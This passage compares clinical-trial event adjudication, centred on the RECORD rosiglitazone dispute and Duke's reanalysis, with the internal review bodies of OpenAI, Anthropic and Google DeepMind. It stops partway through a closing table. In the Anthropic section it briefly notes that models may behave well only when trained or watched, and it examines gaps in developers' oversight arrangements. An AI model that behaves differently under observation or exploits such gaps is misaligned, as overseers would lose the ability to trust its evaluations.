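Godolphin and colleagues report that adjudication cost between about £2,700 and £136,000 in nine stroke trials, an average of £2,295 for each outcome the committee corrected. At that price, correcting a tenth of the 450 heart attacks in the diabetes trial would cost about £103,000. A strict committee can also lengthen a trial that runs until it has a set number of events, because each event the committee rejects must be replaced by another.

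A blinded trial seems to gain little accuracy for this money. One simulation used a trial of 5,000 patients, a fifth of whom had an event, and a treatment that reduced the risk of an event by 18%. The trial's result changed only when random errors affected about 65% of the events. Godolphin and his coauthors conclude that stroke trials with blinded assessors may not need central adjudication. Their simulation is less reassuring for safety trials, because random errors can make a harmful drug look safer.

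Defenders of adjudication can answer that accuracy is only part of its purpose. Farrant and colleagues, whose own trial gained almost nothing from it, mention reassuring people who use the data and meeting regulators' expectations. This has practical value even if the committee changes no result, since a sponsor could lose far more than £100,000 if a regulator doubted its endpoints. But the argument is partly circular, because sponsors pay for committees when regulators recommend them, and regulators may recommend them mainly because they are customary.

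Committees might also deter bias. Investigators who know that experts will read their files have a reason to apply the definitions carefully and avoid wishful verdicts. This effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The comparisons above can't, because their local verdicts came from trials that already had a second assessor, and the sites might have been less careful without one. To measure it, researchers would have to randomly assign some sites or trials to work without a committee, then have blinded experts check the verdicts from both groups.

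The case for paying for central adjudication is much stronger in open-label trials. Godolphin and colleagues describe simulations in which errors favoring one arm could change a trial's result by misclassifying only about 2% to 6% of participants. They add that nobody has yet found a stroke trial in which such bias changed the conclusion. PRECIOUS, an open-label stroke trial, came closer than most. *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale* (Sluis, de Jonge and colleagues, 2025) reports that local investigators and blinded central adjudicators gave the same disability score to 74% of the trial's surviving patients. The main analysis was neutral with either set of scores. But in a simpler analysis of death or dependency, the odds ratio for the anti-nausea drug metoclopramide was 0.73 (0.54 to 1.00) with local scores and 0.84 (0.62 to 1.14) with central ones.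 This was one of several comparisons and the difference may be due to chance, but a sponsor could have presented the local result as a near success.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using a blinded sample of cases to validate unblinded assessments, because a few patients can create the bias and a sample is too small to reveal it reliably. A sponsor of an open-label trial with a subjective endpoint should therefore pay for blinded review of every case, even though checking a sample would be cheaper. It should also pay for a search for events that the sites did not report. In a well-blinded trial with a clear endpoint, a sponsor could reasonably spend the money on enrolling more patients instead.

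## The RECORD trial of rosiglitazone, judged twice

Few trials have their events judged by a second committee. In 2010 the FDA made the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) pay for a second review of the events in RECORD, an open-label trial of its diabetes drug rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia. The second team also searched the trial's records for events that the first committee had never received, so it could check for some errors that a blinded committee cannot correct by itself.

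### A safety alarm and a trial with a broad endpoint

In May 2007 Steven Nissen, the cardiologist who later led LIGHT's steering committee, and Kathy Wolski pooled the results of GSK's trials and reported a 43% higher risk of heart attack on rosiglitazone. They could do this because a legal settlement over a different drug had forced GSK to put its trial summaries online, according to the BMJ feature *Rosiglitazone* (Cohen, 2010). GSK's own pooled analyses in 2005 and 2006 had found increases of 29% and 31% in a wider group of events caused by poor blood flow. But many of the pooled trials were small and short, were designed to measure blood sugar, and had no adjudication committee.

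RECORD was meant to give a better answer. European regulators had asked for it in 2000 as a condition of approving the drug, which they had rejected the year before. Home, Pocock and colleagues (2007) describe the design in *Rosiglitazone Evaluated for Cardiovascular Outcomes*. Between 2001 and 2003, 338 centres in Europe and Australasia recruited 4,447 patients whose blood sugar was still too high on one of two older drugs, metformin or a sulfonylurea. Half the patients added rosiglitazone, and the other half added whichever of the older drugs they were not already taking.

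The main endpoint was a composite of death from a cardiovascular cause and hospitalization for any cardiovascular reason, and either one counted. RECORD was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that a treatment is not worse than existing ones by more than a set margin. The margin was 20%, so rosiglitazone would pass if the upper end of the confidence interval for the hazard ratio was below 1.20.

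An endpoint this broad can easily hide an increase in heart attacks. In the control arm, 323 patients eventually reached the endpoint, but only 56 had a heart attack. If rosiglitazone had caused 43% more heart attacks, 24 more patients would have had one, and the number reaching the endpoint would have risen by at most 7%.

Site investigators reported possible events, and blinded staff at a contractor screened reports of serious side effects for others. A blinded committee of five cardiologists, a neurologist and a diabetologist then judged the possible events.

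In June 2007, weeks after the alarm, the trial's steering committee published an unplanned interim analysis. By then, 217 patients on rosiglitazone and 202 in the control arm had reached the main endpoint, a hazard ratio of 1.08 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.31). Another 91 patients had possible events that the adjudicators had not yet judged. A US Senate report later accused GSK of rushing out the analysis to counter Nissen's paper, while the company said it had wanted to gather more information about the risk to patients.

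*Rosiglitazone evaluated for cardiovascular outcomes in oral agent combination therapy* (Home, Pocock and colleagues, 2009) reports that 321 patients on rosiglitazone and 323 control patients reached the main composite endpoint. The hazard ratio was 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16), so rosiglitazone met the non-inferiority margin. Rosiglitazone also doubled the risk of heart failure, with 61 cases against 29, but the composite did not show this because the rosiglitazone group had fewer strokes and other cardiovascular hospital stays. For heart attacks alone the ratio was 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63), which the investigators called inconclusive. The planners expected 11% of control patients to reach the main endpoint each year, but only about 2.8% of the trial's patients did.

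### Seventy problems in 549 files

In October 2009, the FDA asked Thomas Marciniak, one of its medical officers, to review the trial's cardiovascular events. Companies have to give the FDA their case files as well as their statistics, and one patient's file in RECORD ran to 1,438 pages. Marciniak read the files of 549 patients, 278 on rosiglitazone and 271 in the control arm. He had picked 100 at random, and the rest had been the subject of adjudication disputes.

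He described one patient on rosiglitazone who had spent 67 days in hospital after a severe stroke, though the trial's record showed no cardiovascular problem. Another had gone into hospital with bleeding in the brain, and somebody had deleted all mention of it. A third had died after a hospital stay for a serious heart problem, and the trial listed the cause of death as unknown. RECORD's rules counted unexplained deaths as cardiovascular, so this last error mattered less than it seems.

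Marciniak told Cohen that he had found 70 serious problems, and that they favored rosiglitazone by four to one. In eight of them, all involving patients taking rosiglitazone, nobody had referred a possible event to the adjudicators. He calculated that 15 more heart attacks in the rosiglitazone arm, fewer than one per hundred patients, would have raised the relative risk to 1.4 and made it statistically significant.

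A four-to-one split among 70 problems is about 56 against 14, which gives a z of 5 by the square-root approximation, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Either the people running the trial had treated the two arms differently, or Marciniak had. Karen Murry Mahoney, who led the FDA's diabetes reviewers, later argued that his review was unblinded from the start. According to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA briefing holds sharp criticisms about Avandia review*, she wrote that he had openly discussed patients by number and treatment, and seemed to have masked the treatment assignments in the files himself before reading them. She also reported that FDA inspectors had concentrated on the cases he supplied and found no misconduct or fraud.

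His individual cases are still evidence that the trial lost some events, because a 67-day hospital stay does not depend on the reader's opinion. The four-to-one ratio is much weaker evidence, because a reviewer who knows the treatment and suspects the drug may look harder for missing events among the patients taking it. This is the same bias he suspected in the site investigators, but in the opposite direction.

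In July 2010 the FDA put the question to 33 outside advisers. Marciniak told them he would have rejected the trial's design as biased, because the doctors watching for heart attacks were paid by GSK and knew who was taking its drug. Ellis Unger, a senior FDA official, replied that he found the results "largely free of bias, and very reassuring", according to Drug Discovery and Development's *Outside Experts Advising FDA on Avandia* (2010). He accepted that the trial had left out some heart attacks but pointed out that it had counted deaths accurately and that the deaths showed no disadvantage for rosiglitazone. Health Imaging's *Avandia meeting concludes with 'mixed-bag'; restrictions suggested* reports that Nissen accused GSK of possibly having access to the treatment codes. One adviser, Nancy Geller of the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, thought judging every event again was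 one of the only ways to learn anything from RECORD.

The advisers voted 20 to 12, with one abstention, against taking the drug off the market (Endocrine Society's *Joint Statement for Health Care Providers*). That September the FDA severely restricted rosiglitazone and told GSK to commission an independent review of the adjudication. According to MDedge, a medical news site, the FDA's Joshua Sharfstein said the aim was to catch events that "might have not been properly referred to the adjudication committee".

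### How Duke looked for missing events

GSK hired the Duke Clinical Research Institute, an academic group in North Carolina. *Methodology of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial*, by Lopes, Dickerson and colleagues, describes how Duke looked for possible events. A computer program searched the trial's database for signs of a death, heart attack or stroke, including in side-effect reports that no doctor had called a heart attack. Duke's coordinators then separately checked the paper forms for anything the program had missed.

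The search produced 314 deaths, 2,101 suspected heart attacks and 496 suspected strokes. After removing duplicates and false leads, Duke sent all the deaths, 1,474 suspected heart attacks and 422 suspected strokes to its doctors for review. They confirmed 137 heart attacks, fewer than one in ten of those they judged. The original committee had reviewed only deaths and hospital stays.

Before sending the files to Duke, GSK removed mentions of the treatment and of any other diabetes drugs, since those drugs could reveal the treatment. Duke's staff checked every file and removed more if necessary. Two doctors then judged each event separately, and at least three others settled any disagreement by consensus. They used RECORD's original definitions and a new set that the FDA was developing. The new set allowed doctors to count a heart attack or stroke even if the patient never went to hospital.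 Different pairs of doctors applied the two definitions of a heart attack. As a check, a panel judged 100 of the heart attack and stroke cases again without knowing the first verdicts, and disagreed with one about whether the event had occurred.

Finding new information was much harder. A search company tried to trace patients who had dropped out, and Duke sent hospitals 197 requests for missing details. The hospitals did not answer 74, had nothing to add to 81, and sent something for 42. Some research teams had disbanded since the trial ended in 2008, and some countries' rules kept the records closed. The new details changed only two verdicts on heart attacks, one in each direction. This work added 328 person-years of follow-up to a total of 25,833, or about 1.3%.

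### More events and almost the same ratios

Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues (2013) compare the two committees' verdicts in *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial*. Each cell below gives the number of patients with an event in the rosiglitazone arm and in the control arm, then the hazard ratio with its 95% confidence interval. Cardiovascular deaths include unexplained deaths.

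| Outcome | Original committee | Duke, original definitions | Duke, new definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke | 154 v 165; 0.93 (0.74–1.15) | 181 v 188; 0.95 (0.78–1.17) | 186 v 191; 0.97 (0.79–1.18) |
| Death from any cause | 136 v 157; 0.86 (0.68–1.08) | 139 v 160; 0.86 (0.68–1.08) | 139 v 160; 0.86 (0.68–1.08) |
| Cardiovascular death | 60 v 71; 0.84 (0.59–1.18) | 88 v 96; 0.90 (0.68–1.21) | 88 v 96; 0.90 (0.68–1.21) |
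| Heart attack | 64 v 56; 1.14 (0.80–1.63) | 68 v 60; 1.13 (0.80–1.59) | 72 v 62; 1.15 (0.82–1.62) |
| Stroke | 46 v 63; 0.72 (0.49–1.06) | 50 v 63; 0.79 (0.54–1.14) | 53 v 64; 0.82 (0.57–1.18) |

The row for heart attacks is the most direct test of Marciniak's argument. Under the original definitions, Duke confirmed 11 heart attacks that the first committee had not counted. If site staff had been keeping heart attacks in patients on rosiglitazone from the adjudicators, most of the 11 should have been in that arm, but five were in the rosiglitazone arm and six in the control arm. Duke also rejected three that the first committee had counted, one in the rosiglitazone arm and two in the control arm. The sites and the contractor had missed some heart attacks, as Marciniak said, but not noticeably more in one arm.

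The stroke results became slightly less favorable to rosiglitazone after Duke's review. Seven of the 11 strokes that only Duke counted were in the rosiglitazone group, and the hazard ratio rose from 0.72 to 0.79. With so few events, that difference could easily be due to chance.

The two committees disagreed most about deaths. Both classified the cause of 251 deaths using the same definitions, and they disagreed on 52, about one in five. Many of the disputed patients had cancer. The original committee tended to attribute these deaths to the cancer, while Duke called the cause unknown if nobody had recorded how the disease was progressing in the months before death. Since unexplained deaths counted as cardiovascular, Duke counted 184 cardiovascular deaths, against 131 for the original committee. The extra deaths were split almost evenly, with 28 on rosiglitazone and 25 in the control arm,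 so the hazard ratio moved only from 0.84 to 0.90.

Duke's doctors thought that only 45.5% of the deaths and 78.1% of the heart attacks had enough information for a confident verdict by modern standards. When Mahaffey and colleagues left out the poorly documented events, the ratio was 1.01 (0.79 to 1.30) for the combined outcome and 1.09 (0.75 to 1.60) for heart attacks.

### Was the second committee independent?

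Marciniak was not persuaded, and in a memo for a new hearing in June 2013 he argued that Duke was not truly independent, had a poor record of detecting problems in trials, and had collected very little new information. NEJM's *With One Big Exception FDA Reviewers Back More Benign View of Avandia* (2013) reports that he cited Duke's part in PLATO, the disputed trial of ticagrelor, and a scandal over a Duke researcher who had no connection with the institute. Nissen objected more specifically that GSK, which was facing lawsuits over the drug, had supplied the files that Duke judged (Husten (2013), in *Report on the RECORD Trial Released*).

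The scandal is irrelevant, but the institute had ties to GSK. GSK paid for the work, commented on the plan and made the first attempt at blinding the files. Kenneth Mahaffey, who led the project, had received research grants and consulting fees from GSK. RECORD's lead investigator and the chairman of its original adjudication committee also commented on the draft plan, and later helped write the papers that found their trial had been sound. Because the review was meant to settle a dispute about a sponsor's influence, it should have been more independent of the people whose work it was checking.

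It is harder to see how these ties could have produced the result. Nobody from GSK or the original committee judged events for Duke. Duke's doctors did not know which treatment each patient had received, so even if they had wanted to please GSK, they would not have known which heart attacks to reject. The two teams compared their verdicts only after Duke had given its results to GSK and the FDA, and neither team changed any verdicts afterwards.

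Nissen's point is the stronger one, because a sponsor that wanted to cheat would have had to do it before the files reached Duke. But the FDA had its own copies of the case files, so GSK would have run a serious risk by removing pages. Those copies offered no protection where nobody had sent the hospital notes to GSK.

Other FDA reviewers defended Duke's work. Preston Dunnmon called it "well conceived, well executed, and comprehensive" and saw no convincing evidence that anyone had manipulated RECORD's safety results, according to MDedge's *FDA panel starts review of rosiglitazone CV data*. Three senior officials wrote that the figures on deaths were reassuring and objected to the insulting tone of Marciniak's memos.

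The two sides largely agreed about the trial's design, though. Mahoney called Marciniak's assessment of it useful and objective. An FDA reviewer who agreed with Duke's analysis of deaths still thought that no amount of rigor could make up for a weak and poorly executed trial, and that its open-label design had made heart attacks and strokes especially hard to count. Mahaffey and colleagues themselves wrote that they could not overcome other biases from the open-label design. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether GSK and the people running RECORD had mishandled the events they knew about, and the second reading favored the company on that question.

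### What regulators did with the answer

The June 2013 advisory panel had 26 members. Thirteen voted to modify the restrictions on rosiglitazone, and 12 of those wanted to ease them. Seven voted to remove the restrictions, five to keep them and one to withdraw the drug, according to BioCentury's *FDA panel backs looser Avandia REMS* (2013). Nissen had complained that the FDA chose the panel to whitewash its own part in the affair. Sixteen of the 33 advisers from 2010 did not take part in 2013, and by NEJM's rough count most of them had voted to restrict or withdraw the drug. The change in membership may have affected the size of the majority, so the vote is weaker evidence than the reanalysis.

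The panel also did not vote that the drug was safe. All its members said they could not completely rule out a risk, though NEJM described their concerns as less pressing than before. In November 2013 the FDA removed the limits on prescribing and dispensing, saying that "our level of concern is considerably reduced" (American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013)). Two years later the agency ended the remaining safety programme, having found no important new safety information (FDA, 2015).

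By then, the number of Americans prescribed rosiglitazone had fallen from 2.5 million in 2008 to 4,600 in 2012, according to BioWorld. A reanalysis that takes almost three years may come too late to make much difference to a product, whatever the result.

Europe had gone further in 2010. On the day the FDA restricted rosiglitazone, the European Medicines Agency (2010) recommended suspending its licence, and the drug left the European market over the following months. According to GSK, the suspension would last until somebody produced convincing data identifying a group of patients for whom the drug's benefits outweighed its risks. Duke's result made the evidence of harm look weaker but did not identify such a group, and doctors already had other drugs that lower blood sugar.

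Pooled analyses continued to suggest some harm. Nissen and Wolski updated theirs in 2010 with 56 trials, now including RECORD, and again found higher odds of heart attack (Managed Healthcare Executive). The FDA's updated analysis of randomised trials, prepared for the 2013 hearing, also suggested an increased risk, though NEJM called the results far from conclusive. Pooling adds events, which RECORD had too few of, but it cannot correct for careless recording of heart attacks in the original trials. These findings are compatible with Duke's, because Duke's confidence interval for heart attacks includes both no effect and the 43% increase that first raised concern.

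### Events that nobody wrote down

Duke's work makes it unlikely that biased handling of recorded events changed RECORD's result. It could account much less well for events that were never recorded, which could have happened in two ways.

Some patients stopped coming to visits, so Duke had 25,833 person-years of follow-up for deaths but only 23,692 for the combined outcome. At the trial's average rate of 0.54 heart attacks per 100 person-years, about 12 heart attacks would have gone uncounted in the missing 2,141 person-years. Even if all 12 had been in the rosiglitazone arm, the count would be 80 against 60, with a z of about 1.7, which is not statistically significant. The conclusion would change only if the patients who left were at unusually high risk and mostly in one arm. That is possible, since people often leave a trial because they are ill.

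Other patients kept attending visits, but their doctors may have recorded a smaller share of the heart attacks in one arm than in the other. If they recorded 80% on the drug and 90% in the control arm, as in the earlier open-label example, the 68 and 60 heart attacks that Duke confirmed would correspond to about 85 and 67 actual ones, a ratio of 1.27. Duke's search could not find heart attacks that had left no trace in the forms, and Mahaffey and colleagues acknowledge that the number of unreported events is unknown.

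Deaths are much harder to miss or explain away, and Duke knew whether 96% of the patients were alive at the end. The upper limit of the interval for death from any cause is 1.08, so RECORD is fairly good evidence against a large increase in deaths. It is weaker evidence about heart attacks that patients survived.

Even perfect records would not have settled whether rosiglitazone raises the risk of heart attack, because too few patients had one. Duke's interval runs from a 20% reduction to a 59% increase. To rule out a 20% increase, a trial would need about 460 patients with heart attacks, split equally between its two arms, and RECORD had 128.

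A larger blinded trial called TIDE had already begun comparing rosiglitazone with placebo and with pioglitazone, a similar drug. In 2010 the advisers voted 19 to 11 to let it continue, but the FDA ended it that September on ethical grounds, after it had enrolled about 1,100 of a planned 16,000 patients. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, said the second adjudication of RECORD should provide the answers needed for the best decision about the drug. The second adjudication gave a good answer about how the first committee had classified its files, but RECORD had too few heart attacks, and more could only have come from new patients.

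## What AI developers' documents say about their internal review bodies

In the RECORD dispute, the FDA held GSK's case files and could make the company pay for a second review of them. No US or European agency approves AI models the way the FDA approves drugs. Frontier AI developers instead publish safety frameworks, which describe how they test models for severe risks and how they respond to the results. The frameworks usually define capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards, and someone has to judge whether a model has reached one.

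Suppose a developer tests a new model a month before its planned release, and the model completes 12 of 20 tasks designed to show whether it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards once a model gives an amateur significant help. It is unclear whether completing 12 tasks meets that threshold, and deciding that it does could delay the release by months. Developers' frameworks show who is supposed to decide, but like the FDA's guidance on monitoring committees, they are weak evidence of what happens in practice.

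### OpenAI's advisory group and its two frameworks

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's main policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The thresholds are defined in words. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity can find unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, with little human direction, if it has suitable tools and access.

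Staff run the tests and write a report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, reads the report, judges whether the model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the decision. In the example, the group could conclude that 12 tasks are enough and recommend a delay, but the chief executive could still release the model.

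Like OpenAI's advisory group, a data monitoring committee only advises, but its members do not work for the sponsor. The advisory group is closer to the safety team in the FDA's 2024 draft, which may consist of the sponsor's own staff. The group also depends on the people who do the testing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which does this work, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

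OpenAI also has a compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It serves as the framework that California requires and as the public summary that the European Union's code of practice calls for. OpenAI (2026) introduced it on 28 May and called the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework is probably much harder for a regulator to enforce.

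On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The announcement followed OpenAI's finding that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. If a drug company changed its stopping boundary just as a result approached it, regulators would suspect the company of changing it to suit the result. But two weeks after the announcement OpenAI applied the old threshold to Astra and declared that the model had met it, so Astra did not benefit from the rewrite. It is not yet clear whether the new framework will set an easier test for later models.

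### A board committee that can stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee sits above the staff group. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was a member when the committee began in 2024 but left that September (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). It is now a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, OpenAI Group. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it.

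The committee can order safety measures, up to halting the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release. This is its strongest power, and no data monitoring committee has it over a sponsor. It comes from agreements that OpenAI made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025. If the advisory group and the chief executive both decided that 12 tasks were too few to matter, the committee could still block the model.

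In September 2026 the committee gained a member with unusual technical knowledge, Paul Christiano. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The OpenAI Foundation describes him as a full member of its board and of the safety committee, and a non-voting observer on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described the appointment more broadly, reporting on 9 September that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. In his government job he will take no part in matters that concern OpenAI or in any model evaluations.

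Christiano's observer seat lets him hear what the company's directors hear without sharing responsibility for its profits. But the committee still has a financial tie to the company. The Foundation holds what it calls a significant equity stake in OpenAI Group, and its charitable budget depends partly on that stake, so a long delay to a major model could cost the Foundation money. Bret Taylor chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company. Christiano is also a former employee. A trial sponsor following the FDA's advice would ask every candidate about financial interests, but the Foundation's announcement gives Christiano's old job and no details of any financial interest he may have.

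The safety committee also depends on the company it oversees for information. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, warns that the nonprofit may lack the staff and access it needs for proper oversight, but concedes that much of the relevant information is not public. A trial's data monitoring committee has an independent statistician who can run a new analysis without telling the sponsor. If the safety committee doubted the result of 12 out of 20, it might have to ask the people who ran the test to explain it.

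### Anthropic's two decision-makers

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that follow from it. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest when it updated its policy page on 2 December.

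The policy centres on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The company's experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders to comment too. The chief executive and the officer then approve the report and send it, with their decisions and the internal criticism, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would have no financial stake in the company and would eventually choose a majority of its board.

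The board and the Trust normally learn of a decision after the two executives have made it. They must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on a "marginal risk" argument, which holds that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already about as dangerous. A company falling behind its rivals would be especially tempted to use this argument, so requiring further approval for it is sensible. But the executives and their staff write the report, so they have some control over how important the argument appears.

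Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has several roles that trials usually give to different people. The officer approves releases, interprets the policy, oversees how the company carries it out, proposes changes to it and receives complaints that the company has broken it. The company has added some checks. Staff can complain anonymously, and to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. A complaint about the officer also goes to a board member, and the board hears about complaints every quarter. The company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep current or former employees from raising safety concerns.

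Anthropic also shares the full Risk Report with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with all regular staff. Trials, by contrast, restrict access to interim results. Sharing the report makes it harder for two executives to ignore a bad result, because 200 colleagues can notice. But those colleagues' jobs, and often their savings, also depend on the company.

### Thresholds without a fixed test

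Early versions of Anthropic's policy were more like a trial with a stopping boundary. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, the first version committed the company to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separated what Anthropic will do on its own from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world may be less safe.

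That may be true, but it makes the decision harder to check from outside. A drug company could similarly argue that if its trial stops, patients will just take a rival's worse drug, but a monitoring committee has the narrower job of protecting the patients in the trial. Anthropic does retain some conditional promises. Under one, if it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would have one soon, it would delay development as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained.

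In 2024 the company also stopped naming its decisive tests in advance and began making a general case that a model is far enough from a threshold. It did so because predefined tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The concern about new risks resembles the problem of unexpected harms in the WHI trial. The drawback of the change is that in the 12-out-of-20 example, nobody would have written down beforehand whether 12 was a pass, so people who wanted to release the model could find reasons to call it one.

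Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the only one it defines with much arithmetic. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or that automation has dramatically sped up AI progress. The second test requires roughly double the earlier pace, or two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. The threshold would therefore be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year.

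Anthropic revised this test in July 2026. Under the revised test, if chip shortages slowed everything else down but AI tools did enough of the research to keep progress at ninefold a year instead of threefold, the company would not count this as crossing the threshold. The threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration, and in this case the trend might simply continue. This reasoning is defensible, but the same threshold determines when Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer, so a narrower definition may delay that obligation.

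### The outsiders who read the Risk Reports

An outside review is mandatory only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted, meaning that a reader of the public version could not judge whether the conclusions are right. A report on a model that could help make biological weapons would not require a review, even with every important page redacted, if the model fell below the research threshold for highly capable models.

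Different parties decide whether each condition holds. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted, but the company decides for itself whether a model is highly capable. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an outside review of any Risk Report, or part of one, regardless of what the company concludes. Such a review may be private, so the public might never see the findings.

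Anthropic proposes the reviewers, consults the board and needs the Trust's approval. The reviewers must have experience in testing for dangerous abilities and know how such tests can mislead, for instance if a model behaves well only because it is being trained or watched. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and everyone above them in the organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also must not be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at the company.

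The rules on personal ties are more specific than the FDA's advice to trial sponsors, but the rules on money have gaps. Anthropic excludes teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on it and similar companies, so a group that earned most of its income from AI developers might still qualify. The policy sets no limit on what the company may pay a reviewer and no waiting period before it can hire one. The chair of VIGOR's data monitoring committee signed a consulting contract with Merck shortly after the committee's last formal meeting, and these rules would not clearly prevent a reviewer from doing the same with an AI developer.

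Reviewers receive the report within a week after the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks for their public comments within 30 days. They see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons, though the company can divide the sections among several reviewers. Under the policy, they also get some time for questions, but they are not guaranteed the raw test results or a chance to repeat a test. A reviewer might therefore read that the model completed 12 of 20 tasks without being able to check how staff had scored the other eight.

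The review also comes late, because the reviewer's 30 days begin after the executives have approved the Risk Report, which covers models already in public use. Reports are six months apart, so a model released just after one report's coverage date could be in use for six months or more before an outsider comments on it. Anthropic publishes its own analysis at release if it thinks a model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, but the policy does not require outsiders to review that analysis first. The company says it will try to move the outside review ahead of the board's review.

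The right to publish is the best part of the arrangement. Reviewers may not disclose confidential information, such as a model's size or design, but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Anthropic also asks them to judge whether the redactions were reasonable. Members of a company's monitoring committee rarely have this freedom, which the chair of the EXCEL trial's committee might have used. Anthropic has already tried outside review when it was not required. In May 2026, for example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its review of one section of the February Risk Report (METR, 2026).

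Anthropic has other reviewers that are less independent. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists in its contents a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the misalignment assessment. The Trust contributes closing commentary to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), an annual account of the company's progress. About once a year, another firm or group checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. This reviewer could establish that the executives received the report on time, but would not assess whether they were right about the 12 tasks.

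### Assessors inside the building

Both companies have recently gone beyond reviews of finished reports. In an embedded assessment, outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive such access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also said evaluators should not hold equity in the developer they evaluate.

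On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and "cool off periods". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for Apollo, which is sending six people for four months. OpenAI gives assessors only the internal resources each evaluation needs, so their access is narrower than an employee's. Mowshowitz and several researchers interviewed in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think this falls short of what Altman promised.

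Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it, such as that staff skipped a safety test, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

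OpenAI gave METR less freedom than this in June 2026. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's published evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers could not tell what METR would have written without the approval.

The embedded assessors come closer than any other outsiders to seeing raw results. But each company chose its own assessors, and neither company's announcement gives them a vote on releases.

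### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, now in version 3.1, relies on a launch review forum and internal councils. The February 2025 version gave three examples of these councils: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and adds earlier alert thresholds so that tests give a warning before a model becomes dangerous.

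Under the 2025 text, when a model reached an alert threshold, one or more of the councils had to approve a response plan. Before a general release, a governance body also had to accept the safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk was low enough. In the example, the alert threshold might be 10 tasks. If a model completed 12, a council would decide whether the response plan was good enough.

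The early alert is a good idea. It is somewhat like the looser boundary for harm in a trial, because it lets people act on weaker evidence. But under the text, the company could choose which council would judge a particular model. A monitoring committee's charter names the voting members before the trial begins, so that a sponsor with a worrying result cannot switch to a more favorable group.

### How they compare with a monitoring committee

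The table compares the main review bodies with a typical data monitoring committee in a company trial. The Google DeepMind column is based mostly on the 2025 text.

| | Monitoring committee | OpenAI's advisory group | OpenAI's board committee | Anthropic's chief executive and officer | Anthropic's outside reviewers | Google DeepMind's councils |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
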